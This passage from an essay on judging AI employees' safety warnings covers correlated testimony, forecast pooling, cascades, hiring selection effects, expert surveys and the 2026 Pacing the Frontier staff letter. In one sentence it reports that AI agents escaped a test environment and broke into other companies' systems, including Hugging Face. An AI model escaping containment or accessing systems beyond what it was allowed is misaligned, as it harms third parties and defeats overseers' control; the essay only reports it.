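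But Alexandra also reports that researchers since the 1940s have found workplace rumours to be mostly accurate, and to become more accurate as they circulate. Colleagues care whether such rumours are true, several of them know something relevant, and they learn whose word to trust. A rumour at an AI company about a missed safety report is probably reliable, since plenty of people there could contradict it. But some of the staff also belong to a community with strong beliefs about AI. A rumour that the next model is close to escaping human control fits what some of them already expect, so its popularity among them is weaker evidence that it is true.

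Jennifer Lackey sided with Coady in 2013 and went further. She pointed out that people can agree without depending on each other, because two people can hold identical political views for entirely different reasons. She also distinguished parroting someone from relying on them autonomously, which involves judging whether they are reliable, watching for contrary evidence and comparing what they say with what one already knows. In her view, even a person whose belief rests completely on someone else's word can add support to it by relying on that other person autonomously.

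In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Barnett defended a principle close to Goldman's with an example about chickens. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from how it moves its head, while millions of other people tell from how it struts. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever applies them wrongly. Dawn says a particular chicken is female and everyone else says it is male. An onlooker should be about evenly divided, because the millions all used the same method and so count as one source, even though they are all rational and none of them copied anyone.

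Barnett concluded that the value of agreement depends on whether the onlooker could have predicted it. If Beth's friend Chad was certain to give the same answer as Beth, his answer adds nothing, but it adds something if he might have decided that Beth was unreliable.

This settles much of the dispute. A source whose claim is true is more likely to be reliable than one whose claim is false. A colleague who trusts only reliable sources is therefore somewhat more likely to agree with a true claim than a false one, which is what Goldman required. Coady and Lackey are right that such a colleague's agreement adds some support, though Goldman is right that agreement from someone who repeats whatever the source says adds none.

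The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann questioned the assumption that varied evidence is always better. They showed that repeated results from one instrument can sometimes support a claim more than the same results from different instruments, as Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) explain in *The problem of dependency*. Suppose a detector has a one in ten chance of being perfect, and otherwise goes off at random in one test out of five. If the thing it looks for has a 10 per cent chance of being there, one alarm from each of two such detectors raises that chance to about 21 per cent. Two alarms from one detector raise it to about 30 per cent, because a detector that goes off at random would seldom do so twice in a row.

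By the same reasoning, if the worry is careless mistakes, one employee with several observations that support the same conclusion might be more convincing than two strangers with one observation each. But critics who argue from predisposition suspect that the employee would give a warning whatever the evidence, in which case a second warning from the same person adds nothing. Anyone who suspects this of Ruiz should want to hear from another witness.

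### Shared outlook and shared source

Barnett's test gives different results for the forecasts in a warning than for its factual details. A reader who knows that an engineer has spent ten years in the AI safety community could probably have predicted that the engineer would forecast disaster, but not that the engineer would say a safety report arrived on 9 March.

People who share an outlook (similar beliefs, values or training) don't necessarily share a source (the document, person or conversation their information came from). Two effective altruists who each saw a different document still corroborate each other on what happened, but their agreement adds very little support to a forecast that both took from the same essays.

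An outlook can still weaken each report. Suppose that people who fear AI are readier to believe the worst of their employer, so that each of the three employees in the earlier example would make a false accusation with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. Each report now has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three found out separately, a reader who knows about their outlook and has allowed for it can still multiply the ratios, and ends up 47 per cent confident. That is lower than the 75 per cent the reader would reach if the three had no such bias, but higher than the 25 per cent if three unbiased people had repeated one source.

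Sharing a source is also a matter of degree. Pilditch and colleagues describe someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a storm. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, then say one is coming. Each has consulted a weather report that is right 80 per cent of the time, and each passes on the forecast correctly 80 per cent of the time. Hearing from Alex should raise the person's estimate to 68 per cent. Hearing from Jessie as well should raise it to 82 per cent if the friends consulted different reports, and to 76 per cent if they consulted the same one. Jessie still adds something when the report is shared, because Alex might have garbled it. But even a thousand friends relying on that one report could not raise the estimate above 80 per cent, because they could only confirm what it predicted.

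In each of four invented examples, two employees support Ruiz's claim that her company released its model on 3 March, before it received the outside safety report on 9 March.

Okafor and Lind are both effective altruists, used to share a flat, and think AI will probably kill everyone. Okafor opened the email that delivered the report, and Lind approved the assessors' invoice, which gives the delivery date. Both say the report was delivered on 9 March. They corroborate each other strongly on this, because their views on extinction don't explain why they give the same date. Friends could have agreed on a story, though, so an investigator should ask for the email and the invoice. If Okafor and Lind also say that AI will probably kill everyone, the second forecast adds little to the first.

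Chen fears AI and Dunne thinks such fears are ridiculous, but both heard about the six days from Ruiz over lunch. Their agreement on the date therefore adds little to Ruiz's own account, though a newspaper might make a lot of it because their views are so different. Coady would give Dunne's agreement some weight because Dunne believed Ruiz despite having every reason to be sceptical. That is fair, but his agreement deserves much less weight than it would if he had seen the report arrive.

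Marsh and Patel share an outlook and read the same internal memo, which gives 9 March as the date. Like Alex and Jessie, they confirm only what their source says. If the memo's date is wrong, both of them are wrong too.

Weber, an engineer who is frightened of AI, saw the assessors' email. Silva, a sales manager who isn't, took a call on 5 March from a customer asking where the promised safety report was. Because they differ in both outlook and source, they corroborate each other on the missing report better than any other pair of the four. They don't corroborate each other on the forecast of extinction, because Silva thinks it is wrong. A reader who trusts Silva should become more confident that the report is missing and, if anything, less confident in the forecast.

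A critic who counted ties to effective altruism would trust Chen and Dunne more than Okafor and Lind, but Okafor and Lind deserve more trust about the date. People may intuitively make the same mistake. Pilditch and colleagues report that people tend not to notice how little extra witnesses add when they share the same evidence, but seem to judge the effect of a shared background more accurately.

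The distinction is harder to apply when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the assessors' email had said "main findings attached, full version to follow". Okafor and Lind might both conclude that the company still had no safety report, while Silva would conclude that it did. Because Okafor and Lind share an inclination, they could make the same mistake even when working from separate documents.

Shared funding can have a similar effect on professional judgments. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to make a reader wary when several studies with the same kind of sponsor are favourable, even if the researchers worked separately. A critic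 could reasonably raise the same concern about agreement among safety researchers whose donors all expect disaster, or among engineers whose shares would lose value if one happened.

### How many opinions a group of forecasts is worth

Forecasts need a different calculation because readers usually want to average them. Averaging partly cancels the errors if some people guess too high and others too low, but not if they all err in the same direction.

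Suppose n people make forecasts. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors spread, and each pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. When ρ is 0, one person's error tells nothing about another's, and when it is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of the average forecast's error is then

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The average of k independent forecasts would have an error variance of σ² ÷ k. Making the two equal shows how many independent forecasts the group is worth:

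k = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Thirteen people, the number who signed the Right to Warn letter, count as about 3.8 independent forecasters when ρ is 0.2 and about 1.9 when it is 0.5. As the group grows, k approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, so a group of any size counts as at most five forecasters at ρ = 0.2 and two at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.2, twenty people count as 4.2 and a thousand as just under 5. This limit is relevant to mass statements such as the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development.

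Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits "remarkably low". Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies this equivalence to panels of judges. Twelve judges with similar training, whose biases have a correlation of 0.9, remove no more bias than 1.1 independent judges would. But averaging removes most of their random variation, so the panel becomes more confident while staying almost as biased as a single member.

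*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken agreement among AI models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 examples that people had already labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 per cent for independent judges of the same ability.

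Nobody appears to have measured ρ for the staff of AI companies, but it is probably well above zero. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, a review of ways to pool forecasts, describes high correlation as typical of expert opinion, and *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that people's predictions become more correlated when they can see one another's. AI safety researchers often discuss their estimates of catastrophe with each other. Optimists at start-ups talk to each other too, so the same formula also reduces their effective number of independent opinions.

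A critic can't work out ρ, the correlation between worried employees' errors, just from their agreement, since they might agree because they are right. Kohli could calculate it because the answers were known. Researchers could ask AI staff for several hundred short-term forecasts, such as test scores and release dates, and compare the errors once the results were in. That would be useful, but people who make different mistakes about next year's test scores could still make the same mistake about extinction.

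Until someone does this, the formula is most useful for showing whose forecast would add the most. Suppose ρ is 0.5 within each of two communities and 0 between them. Thirteen forecasters from one community are then worth about 1.9 independent forecasters, while six from one and seven from the other are worth about 3.5. A group of thirteen effective altruists would gain little from a fourteenth, but it might gain a good deal from a well-informed person who came to the subject another way.

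The formula does not suit eyewitness accounts such as Okafor's and Lind's, which are not estimates to be averaged. Their accounts are valuable because it would be hard to explain why both said the safety report arrived on 9 March if it hadn't, and one authentic email could settle the question on its own. A critic who applied the formula to eyewitnesses might also mistake correlation between their statements for correlation between their errors. Thirteen people who all saw the same date and reported it correctly would then seem to count as only one witness.

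Yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a company's tests would catch a deceptive model, also need separate treatment. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes a simulation of fourteen advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they were independent, they would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 they were all wrong about once in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5 about once in 66. (These correlations are between hidden scores that determine whether each adviser is right, so they can't go straight into the formula for k.) Even a mild shared tendency therefore makes agreement among a whole panel of specialists much less reassuring than it looks.

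### Cascades

A belief can spread to many people without gaining any evidential support. In an information cascade, people copy those who went before them because this seems wiser than relying on the little they know. Coady uses economic research on cascades to explain what he thinks Goldman got right.

Suppose a hundred employees decide in turn whether to sign a letter accusing their company of skipping safety reviews. Before anyone signs, the accusation has an even chance of being true. Each employee has one private hint, such as an overheard remark, with a two-in-three chance of being right. The first two employees' hints support the accusation, so both sign. The third employee's hint points the other way, but she can infer that the first two had hints in favour. That makes it two against one, so she signs too. The fourth learns nothing from her signature, because she would have signed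 whatever her hint was. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

The letter ends up with a hundred signatures based on two hints, which justify 80 per cent confidence. The other 98 signatures add no evidence, even though every signatory behaved sensibly. If the hundred employees had written down their hints before seeing any names, about 67 of the hints would probably have been correct, and a reader could have been practically certain of the truth.

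Real employees have more evidence than one overheard remark, and people who might lose their jobs by signing have a strong reason to think for themselves. The example therefore understates how much evidence a staff letter provides. But it gives organisers a good reason to collect signatures privately and to ask each person what they have seen as well as whether they agree.

In an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so that others hear it more often too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, used this idea to help explain why Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's similar post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Nearly all of those viewers knew nothing about what happened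 inside either company, so they could not corroborate the posts by sharing them. Colleagues who publicly backed Coxon could corroborate his account to the extent that they had seen for themselves what he described.

Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Dismissing a claim because it went viral is the same mistake as believing it for that reason. Likewise, the thousands of posts that called effective altruism a doomer cult after Coxon resigned are no evidence that he was wrong.

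## Whether staff were worried before they were hired, and who else is worried

The argument from predisposition gets much of its force from a selection effect. People who already think AI could kill everyone have more reason than most to apply for a job making it safer, and managers may prefer applicants who take the danger seriously. If most of a safety team is frightened, that may reflect who joined rather than what they saw at work, just as the number of sick people in a hospital doesn't show that hospitals make people ill.

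### Worry before and after joining

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that an AI company is careless about safety. An employee then tells the reader whether she was worried about AI when she joined and whether she is worried a year later. The probabilities in this table are made up, on the assumption that people who join worried mostly stay worried even at a careful company, while people who join unworried seldom become worried unless they see something wrong.

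| When she joined | A year later | Probability if the company is careless | Probability if it is careful | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new confidence that it is careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Worried | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 27% |
| Worried | Not worried | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Not worried | Worried | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 67% |
| Not worried | Not worried | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 20% |

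An employee's worry is strong evidence that the company is careless if it began on the job, but very weak evidence if she was already worried when she was hired, because she would probably still be worried if the company were careful. The same reasoning can favor the company, since someone who joined worried and then stopped worrying is better evidence that it is careful than a colleague who never worried.

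Readers often don't know whether an employee was worried before being hired, but they may know how the company recruited. If 80 per cent of a safety team were already worried when they joined, learning that a randomly chosen member is worried now raises the reader's confidence only to 28 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if only 20 per cent were already worried. So a critic who shows that a team hired heavily from the AI safety community has given a real reason to treat the team's worry as weaker evidence.

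The table probably gives too much weight to converts' warnings. New employees can pick up fear from their colleagues, as they might any other opinion. If that happens at careful companies too, the probabilities in the third row might be 0.40 and 0.20, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 2. Converts may also exaggerate how relaxed they used to be, because a change of heart makes a better story. Something they wrote before taking the job is much better evidence of their earlier views than their memory is.

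The table also covers only how employees feel about AI, not factual claims such as Ruiz's about the date of the safety report.

### People who turn the jobs down and people who leave

Selection also works in the other direction, because optimists want to work at AI companies. When the Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and the American public in 2024, 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The experts know more about AI, which may explain some of the gap, but people also tend to choose careers in technologies they like.

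Some of the most frightened people never apply. 80,000 Hours lists the risk of speeding up AI development as a reason not to take a job at an AI company. Others join and then resign. Suppose 100 people join a company, 40 of them worried, and 20 of the worried ones later leave. In a survey of the remaining 80, 25 per cent would be worried. A journalist who interviewed only the people who left would find that all of them were. Neither result would show that 40 per cent were worried when they joined.

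Worried employees who own shares have a financial reason to stay and say nothing. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic hoped to do so as early as mid-October. An employee with doubts could easily decide to wait until she had sold some of her shares.

Safety teams therefore probably contain more worried people than a random group of equally well-informed people would, and the rest of the company probably contains fewer. A survey that followed a company's staff from hiring to departure would show how large these two effects are, but no AI company appears to have published one. A rougher check is to survey a group of AI researchers, most of whom don't work on safety or have any connection to the movement.

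### Surveys of AI researchers

An early survey shows how much estimates of the danger from AI depend on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that the development of superintelligent AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Both researchers were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted responded. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave the "extremely bad" outcome an average chance of 24 per cent, while some of the most-cited AI researchers gave it 8 per cent. People who attend AGI conferences are likely to think AGI is possible and important, so the gap is consistent with a selection effect.

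The best-known survey since then is from AI Impacts, the research group where Kokotajlo once worked. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher numbers. When the question covered only the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4 per cent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

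The group chose its sample by publication record, and most people who publish at AI conferences have nothing to do with effective altruism, though a critic might suspect that the group's EA roots led it to ask leading questions. A bigger problem is that only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger was negligible, only about 6 per cent of the invited researchers would have given it a chance of 10 per cent or more. The true share is probably a good deal higher, since people ignore surveys for many reasons, but the survey can't show how much higher.

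Audiences can be far more worried than researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people at a Harvard event, who were asked nearly the same question before it began, gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent. The paper attributes the difference partly to audience members having chosen to attend. It also mentions changes to the question and the progress of AI in the two years between the surveys.

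That progress makes the 2023 answers hard to use now. Most of the respondents had never seen an AI agent do a full day's programming, and they may have become more or less worried since. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the survey as the human comparison when putting the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Asking the models to reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty. The agreement among the models adds little to the human answers, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

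The surveys indicate only that in 2023 many AI researchers outside the movement thought a catastrophe was possible, and that a typical respondent thought it unlikely. An employee who says the chance is 5 per cent is expressing an ordinary opinion in the field. A critic may fairly ask for reasons from one who says 70 per cent, which is well outside the ordinary range.

### Why informed people disagree

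Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025 and found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they might not be able to control. Of all the experts surveyed, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and their own survival.

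In Field's survey, the experts least worried about AI were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. People who worry about AI might conclude that the sceptics haven't studied the arguments. Sceptics could answer that people don't usually study a subject they find implausible, and that those who do learn its vocabulary often learn it from believers. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to teach the arguments to a random group of experts and see whether they became more worried.

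The Forecasting Research Institute has come closer to such an experiment. In a tournament it ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. The institute then recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

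This result partly supports the critics. A gap that wide after weeks of shared reading and discussion probably comes from more than missing facts, and the forecasts must depend heavily on broader assumptions about how the world changes. But the sceptics have such assumptions too. The two sides were also closer than they appear from the headline figures, and disagreed mainly about how soon things might go badly wrong. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the probability at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40.

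The worried participants came through referrals from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and from the EA community. The study therefore can't show whether worried people without EA connections are as hard to persuade as these participants were.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. It did so in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, the sceptical superforecasters by a wider margin. But the institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy on shorter-term questions and their view of extinction, so this doesn't show that the experts' 3 per cent estimate of extinction risk was better than the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

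In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined how the AI safety community produces its beliefs. They argued that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. The same community recruits newcomers, gives them reading, pays for some of their work and judges its quality. Universities do much of this too, but an academic discipline usually has more outsiders who gain by proving it wrong. The paper gives good reason to expect members' forecasts to contain similar errors, and so to count them as fewer independent opinions than there are members, but it doesn't test whether the forecasts are wrong.

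### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The largest public statement by AI employees appeared on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Companies and countries may need to buy time to deal with the risks, but each is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to make everyone slow down together. The letter's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

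The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The count passed 1,200 the next day and later reached about 1,300. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the first day's list as *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Anthropic employees provided 533 of the signatures, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62.

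Many signatories were senior. They included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes OpenAI's statement that AI progress might one day be so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

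Some reports made the letter sound more drastic than it was. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, said the signatories had urged the government to slow AI down, but they had asked for the means to do so later. In Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause".

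About 70 signatories added comments, and their views differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI without careful preparation could do more harm than good. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

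The signatures are therefore good evidence that many people who build AI, including some who run the research, think the world may need to slow it down and isn't ready to. They are not evidence for any particular chance of extinction, because the letter doesn't mention extinction and someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 90. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the letter played down a disagreement among experts about whether the chance of destroying civilisation was between 2 and 20 per cent or over 90. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately vague, but defended it because fewer people would have signed a plainer letter.

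The signatures also don't show what a typical employee thinks. Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to calculate that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of 28 July, according to figures reproduced by Mowshowitz. The others may have disagreed with the letter, been too busy to sign, or not known about it. Signing was also fairly safe for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employers supported the letter, so it is weaker evidence of conviction than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names.

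### Who organised the letter

In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). Wang argued that people linked to effective altruism had used the letter, the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support, and Wang traced their leaders and donors to the movement.

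The evidence of close ties to effective altruism is strongest for Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders. Hedley has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at the movement's main conference in 2016 and worked at Longview Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder, from 2024 to 2025. Wang points out that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley worked at Longview, so the grant isn't evidence about Hedley. Hedley also advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in its early years, which is a more obvious reason to care how AI companies behave.

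The case against Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, is much weaker. Wang writes that Adler used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, was a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is best known as a leading writer in progress studies, a movement that studies why living standards rise and how to make them rise faster. In 2021 he posted a question on the EA Forum titled *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* ("XR" means existential risk), writing as someone from progress studies who wanted to understand how the two communities differed. A person can be sympathetic to both, but Crawford was plainly not presenting himself there as an effective altruist, and having worked at his institute is not evidence that Adler is one.

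Wang's other evidence about Adler is a donation to a political committee whose money comes mostly from a group that Anthropic funds. The donation suggests that Adler and Anthropic want some of the same laws, but it doesn't show that either got the idea from effective altruism. Adler's years as a safety researcher at OpenAI are a simpler explanation for an interest in AI safety.

Encode, which helped with the letter, is linked to the movement through its funding. One of its supporters is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who fears AI.

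Wang's evidence makes it likely that people with EA ties did much of the organising, but it doesn't explain why more than a thousand people signed. Wang, like CNN, describes the letter as a call to slow AI down, which makes the signatories sound more like a single faction than they were. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the Right to Warn letter in 2024, signed this one with reservations. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan before joining OpenAI. A critic who accepts Torres's description of Anthropic as an EA organisation, and so ignores the 533 Anthropic employees who signed, would still have to explain 601 signatures from other companies.

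The organisers could still have influenced what the public saw, because they had a say in the letter's wording and in whom they approached. Mowshowitz thought they had concentrated on senior people. That is a good reason not to treat the letter as an opinion poll. Companies could find out how representative it was by putting the same request to a random sample of their staff and letting them answer anonymously.

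Wang's method would also be easy to apply to the Stanford Review. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper and later Palantir, where Sankar is an executive. These ties don't affect whether Hedley spoke at an EA conference in 2016.

### Insiders with few known ties

Geoffrey Hinton is the hardest insider to dismiss as a product of effective altruism. He had worked on neural networks for about four decades when he left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He has since supported some of the movement's causes, including the Right to Warn letter, and Sutskever was once his student, but his career and reputation did not depend on EA money.

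Hinton is only partly a convert, though people often describe him as one. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that he was already "in the camp that is hopeless" about advanced AI, because he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. He kept working on it because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". But he thought that AI as capable as people would arrive no sooner than 2070. In 2023 he put it five to twenty years away. He said he changed his estimate because Google's language models could explain jokes so well, and because he had realised that digital systems can share what they learn by copying it, which brains cannot do.

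On timing, Hinton belongs in the third row of the table. He changed his mind late in his career, for reasons he could describe, and AI's rapid progress since then has supported his view. His forecast of what such AI will do to people has less support. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has followed the field for as long and still thinks the fear of extinction is absurd.

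Pachocki still runs OpenAI's research, so he has the advantage of seeing its current work. In September 2026 he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He was admitting a weakness in his own work and asking for limits on his own company.

Other insiders have warned about different problems. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on augmented-reality glasses at Meta, led OpenAI's robotics and hardware teams from November 2024 until March 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* that Kalinowski left over the company's dealings with the Pentagon. "Doomer" poorly describes someone worried about how soldiers and police will use AI, and a critic who called her one would still have to answer her complaint.

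David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and called for the kind of rigour that nuclear plants require. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as its systems become more capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its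 safety measures.

Robinson has no known tie to effective altruism, though he may have had one. Without knowing how he felt about AI when he joined, a reader can't tell which row of the table he belongs in. A reader can't infer this from how long he stayed, because he may have become alarmed only as the failures grew, or he may have been alarmed for years and kept quiet.

But his argument depends very little on his state of mind. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in he used as an example and published the safety reports he worked on, so other specialists can judge whether the company found its problems before or after release. Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than a nuclear plant could reasonably demand less rigour than he does. *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) appeared under a headline that put Robinson's resignation next to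 another expert's "50% chance we all die". A reader who found that number ridiculous might easily have dismissed Robinson too, although his complaint was about how OpenAI launches its products.

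## What attacks on motive do to a warning, and how the law treats motive

Attacking a scientist's motives can reduce belief in a claim about as much as pointing out a serious flaw in the research. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from across the United States.

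Participants read scientific claims and rated each from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers used fictional or obscure claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers, so that few people would already have an opinion. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. The table shows how far each attack moved the average rating towards opposition. The effect size, in brackets, is that shift divided by how much individual shifts varied. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

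| Attack | What participants read about the foot-powder researcher | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the evidence | The study had no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Misconduct in this study | He fabricated some of its data | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Misconduct in the past | He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
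| Poor education | His university was known for very low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field thought him sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The first four attacks all reduced belief, and the differences between them were too small to be statistically reliable. The attacks on the scientist's competence had no detectable effect.

It was reasonable for participants to trust a paid consultant less, since they had only his word. But a consultancy only makes bias more likely, whereas a study without a control group can't show that the powder did anything. People who mark both claims down equally give the consultancy too much weight or the missing control group too little. Some participants may not have understood why the flaws mattered, though Barnes and colleagues thought most would have, because the questionnaires described the flaws explicitly.

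If people react to AI employees the same way, a critic who mentions Ruiz's grant from an EA donor could damage her warning about as much as one who finds a fault in her tests, and with much less work. Calling her a "doomer" might do less damage, because the word mostly insults her judgment. That may be one reason critics put so much effort into tracing grants.

But the experiments differ from real AI warnings. The scientist had a financial conflict of interest, and his finding suited the company that paid him, whereas AI employees are accused of sharing a worldview. Many people also already have opinions about AI, so a single sentence may influence them less. And participants never saw the scientist answer the attack or produce his data.

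Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how the effective-altruist label affects people's belief in an AI employee's warning. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning people to four groups and giving each group Ruiz's letter. One group would read it alone, another with the label, another with the company's dated safety report, and another with both. Researchers could then ask people whether they believed each of her three sentences, to see whether the label makes them doubt the date as well as the forecast.

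### How people judge a whistleblower's motives

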